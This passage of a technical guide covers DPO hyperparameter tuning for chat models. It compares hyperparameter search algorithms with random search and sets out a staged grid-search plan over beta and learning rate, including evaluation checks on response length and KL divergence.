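The correlations also benefit from each checkpoint coming from the same run as the final model. A lucky seed that helped the run early on may also have helped at the end, so a checkpoint can predict the result of its own run better than that of a new run with the same settings.

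Search algorithms use the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next. Mahadik and colleagues compared four of them with random search:

- TPE and CQR finish every run, and use the scores to propose promising settings. CQR also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
- ASHA stops the weaker runs at intermediate checkpoints and gives the compute to the stronger ones.
- BOHB does both.

For this comparison, they fitted four different interpolation models to the scores of their finished runs instead of training new models. The algorithms searched the estimated scores and could not leave the tested range, so none of them could have found a beta below 0.01.

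With a budget of about 16 full runs, CQR was the only algorithm that clearly beat random search under all four interpolation models. Its average gain in standardized chat score was 0.08 to 0.16, on top of random search's 0.95 to 1.22. The gains varied with model size, and at 1.7B no algorithm had a clear advantage. With a budget of about two full runs, no algorithm detectably beat random search, because the budget usually ran out before the algorithms could use their earlier results.

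### A tuning plan for a small budget

Suppose a developer wants to train an SFT checkpoint with 8 billion parameters on about 60,000 chat preference pairs, using the standard DPO loss. One epoch in batches of 128 takes about 470 updates. On UltraFeedback, Mahadik and colleagues' runs at this size took about 19 H100-hours each. The plan below takes as much compute as 7.4 full runs, or about 140 H100-hours.

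| Stage | Runs | Share of an epoch | Cost in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grid | 9 | 30% | 2.7 |
| Wider grid | 2 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Finish the best three | 3 | Remaining 70% | 2.1 |
| Repeat the best two with a new seed | 2 | 100% | 2.0 |

The developer should first pick at least two chat benchmarks, because benchmarks can rank the same runs very differently, and add GSM8K and IFEval to detect lost abilities. The developer should also score the SFT checkpoint on all of them, because the worst DPO settings scored below it.

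The questions used for tuning should differ from those used to report the final results. Curci and colleagues, for example, chose their settings on GSM8K's training questions, ARC-Challenge's validation questions and a separate test of instruction following, IFBench. They then reported results on other questions.

One judge is usually enough to rank settings at 8 billion parameters, but a second is worth adding below 1 billion. Mahadik and colleagues compared two judges and found that their top five settings by Elo rating had only one in common at 0.6B, but all five at 4B.

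A reasonable grid has nine settings, combining betas of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.04 with learning rates of 5e-7, 1.5e-6 and 4e-6. The best betas in the earlier chat sweeps were between 0.003 and 0.05. The learning rates cover most of the best ones in those sweeps, as well as 4e-6, which did best on UltraFeedback for Mahadik and colleagues.

The usual default of 0.1 was never the best beta in a chat sweep, so testing it can wait until the wider grid. For mathematics or short answers, all three betas should be higher. With 2,000 updates instead of 470, the learning rates should be about a quarter as high. For length-normalized DPO with 500-token answers, the equivalent betas are 1.5, 5 and 20.

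The first three runs should use a beta of 0.01 and the three learning rates, because a wrong learning rate hurt results the most when Mahadik and colleagues copied settings between model sizes. If none of these runs beats the SFT checkpoint, the developer should check the data and the code before trying more betas.

Each run should stop at 30% of an epoch so that its checkpoint can be scored. The learning-rate schedule should still be the one for a full epoch, so that the best runs can continue from where they stopped. Scoring takes fairly little compute. Mahadik and colleagues used roughly one H100-hour per checkpoint on all 11 benchmarks with two judges.

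The developer should also record the average response length and the KL divergence from the reference model. If win rate and length rise together, the developer can check whether the model has only become wordier by looking at the length-controlled win rate or having a person read a few dozen answers. If the KL divergence has barely changed, the run needs a higher learning rate or more updates.

If the best setting is at an edge of the grid, the next runs should extend the grid past that edge. If a beta of 0.003 is best, the next run should use 0.001, and if 0.04 is best, it should use 0.1. The learning rate can likewise go down to 2e-7 or up to 8e-6. Two extra runs are enough for one step in each direction that needs it. If the three betas score about the same at the best learning rate, lowering beta further probably won't help, because the run is too short or too slow for beta to matter.

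**Finishing three runs is safer than finishing one**, because the eventual winner can rank second or third early on, as happened in the Llama 1B runs. The developer should score each run again at about 60% of the epoch and at the end. If the earlier checkpoint is better, a lower learning rate or a higher beta is worth trying with any leftover budget.

The three finalists can be ranked by average chat score, after a check that none has gotten worse on GSM8K or IFEval. A one-point drop is within the noise on both.

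The developer can train the two best settings again with another seed, because a single run of each can't show how often two close settings would rank in the opposite order. If the order changes, the developer can treat the two as equal in quality and keep the one with the smaller KL divergence, which changed the model less.

A search algorithm isn't needed at this size. In the simulations, it had no advantage with a budget of two full runs and a modest advantage with 16. The simulations didn't include a budget of seven.

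When the model or dataset changes, the beta that worked best before should be the centre of a new grid search. On the 4B Qwen3 model, copying the best setting from the 1.7B model gave a regret of 1.00, while choosing a setting from the 4B model's own runs after 30% of training gave a regret of zero.
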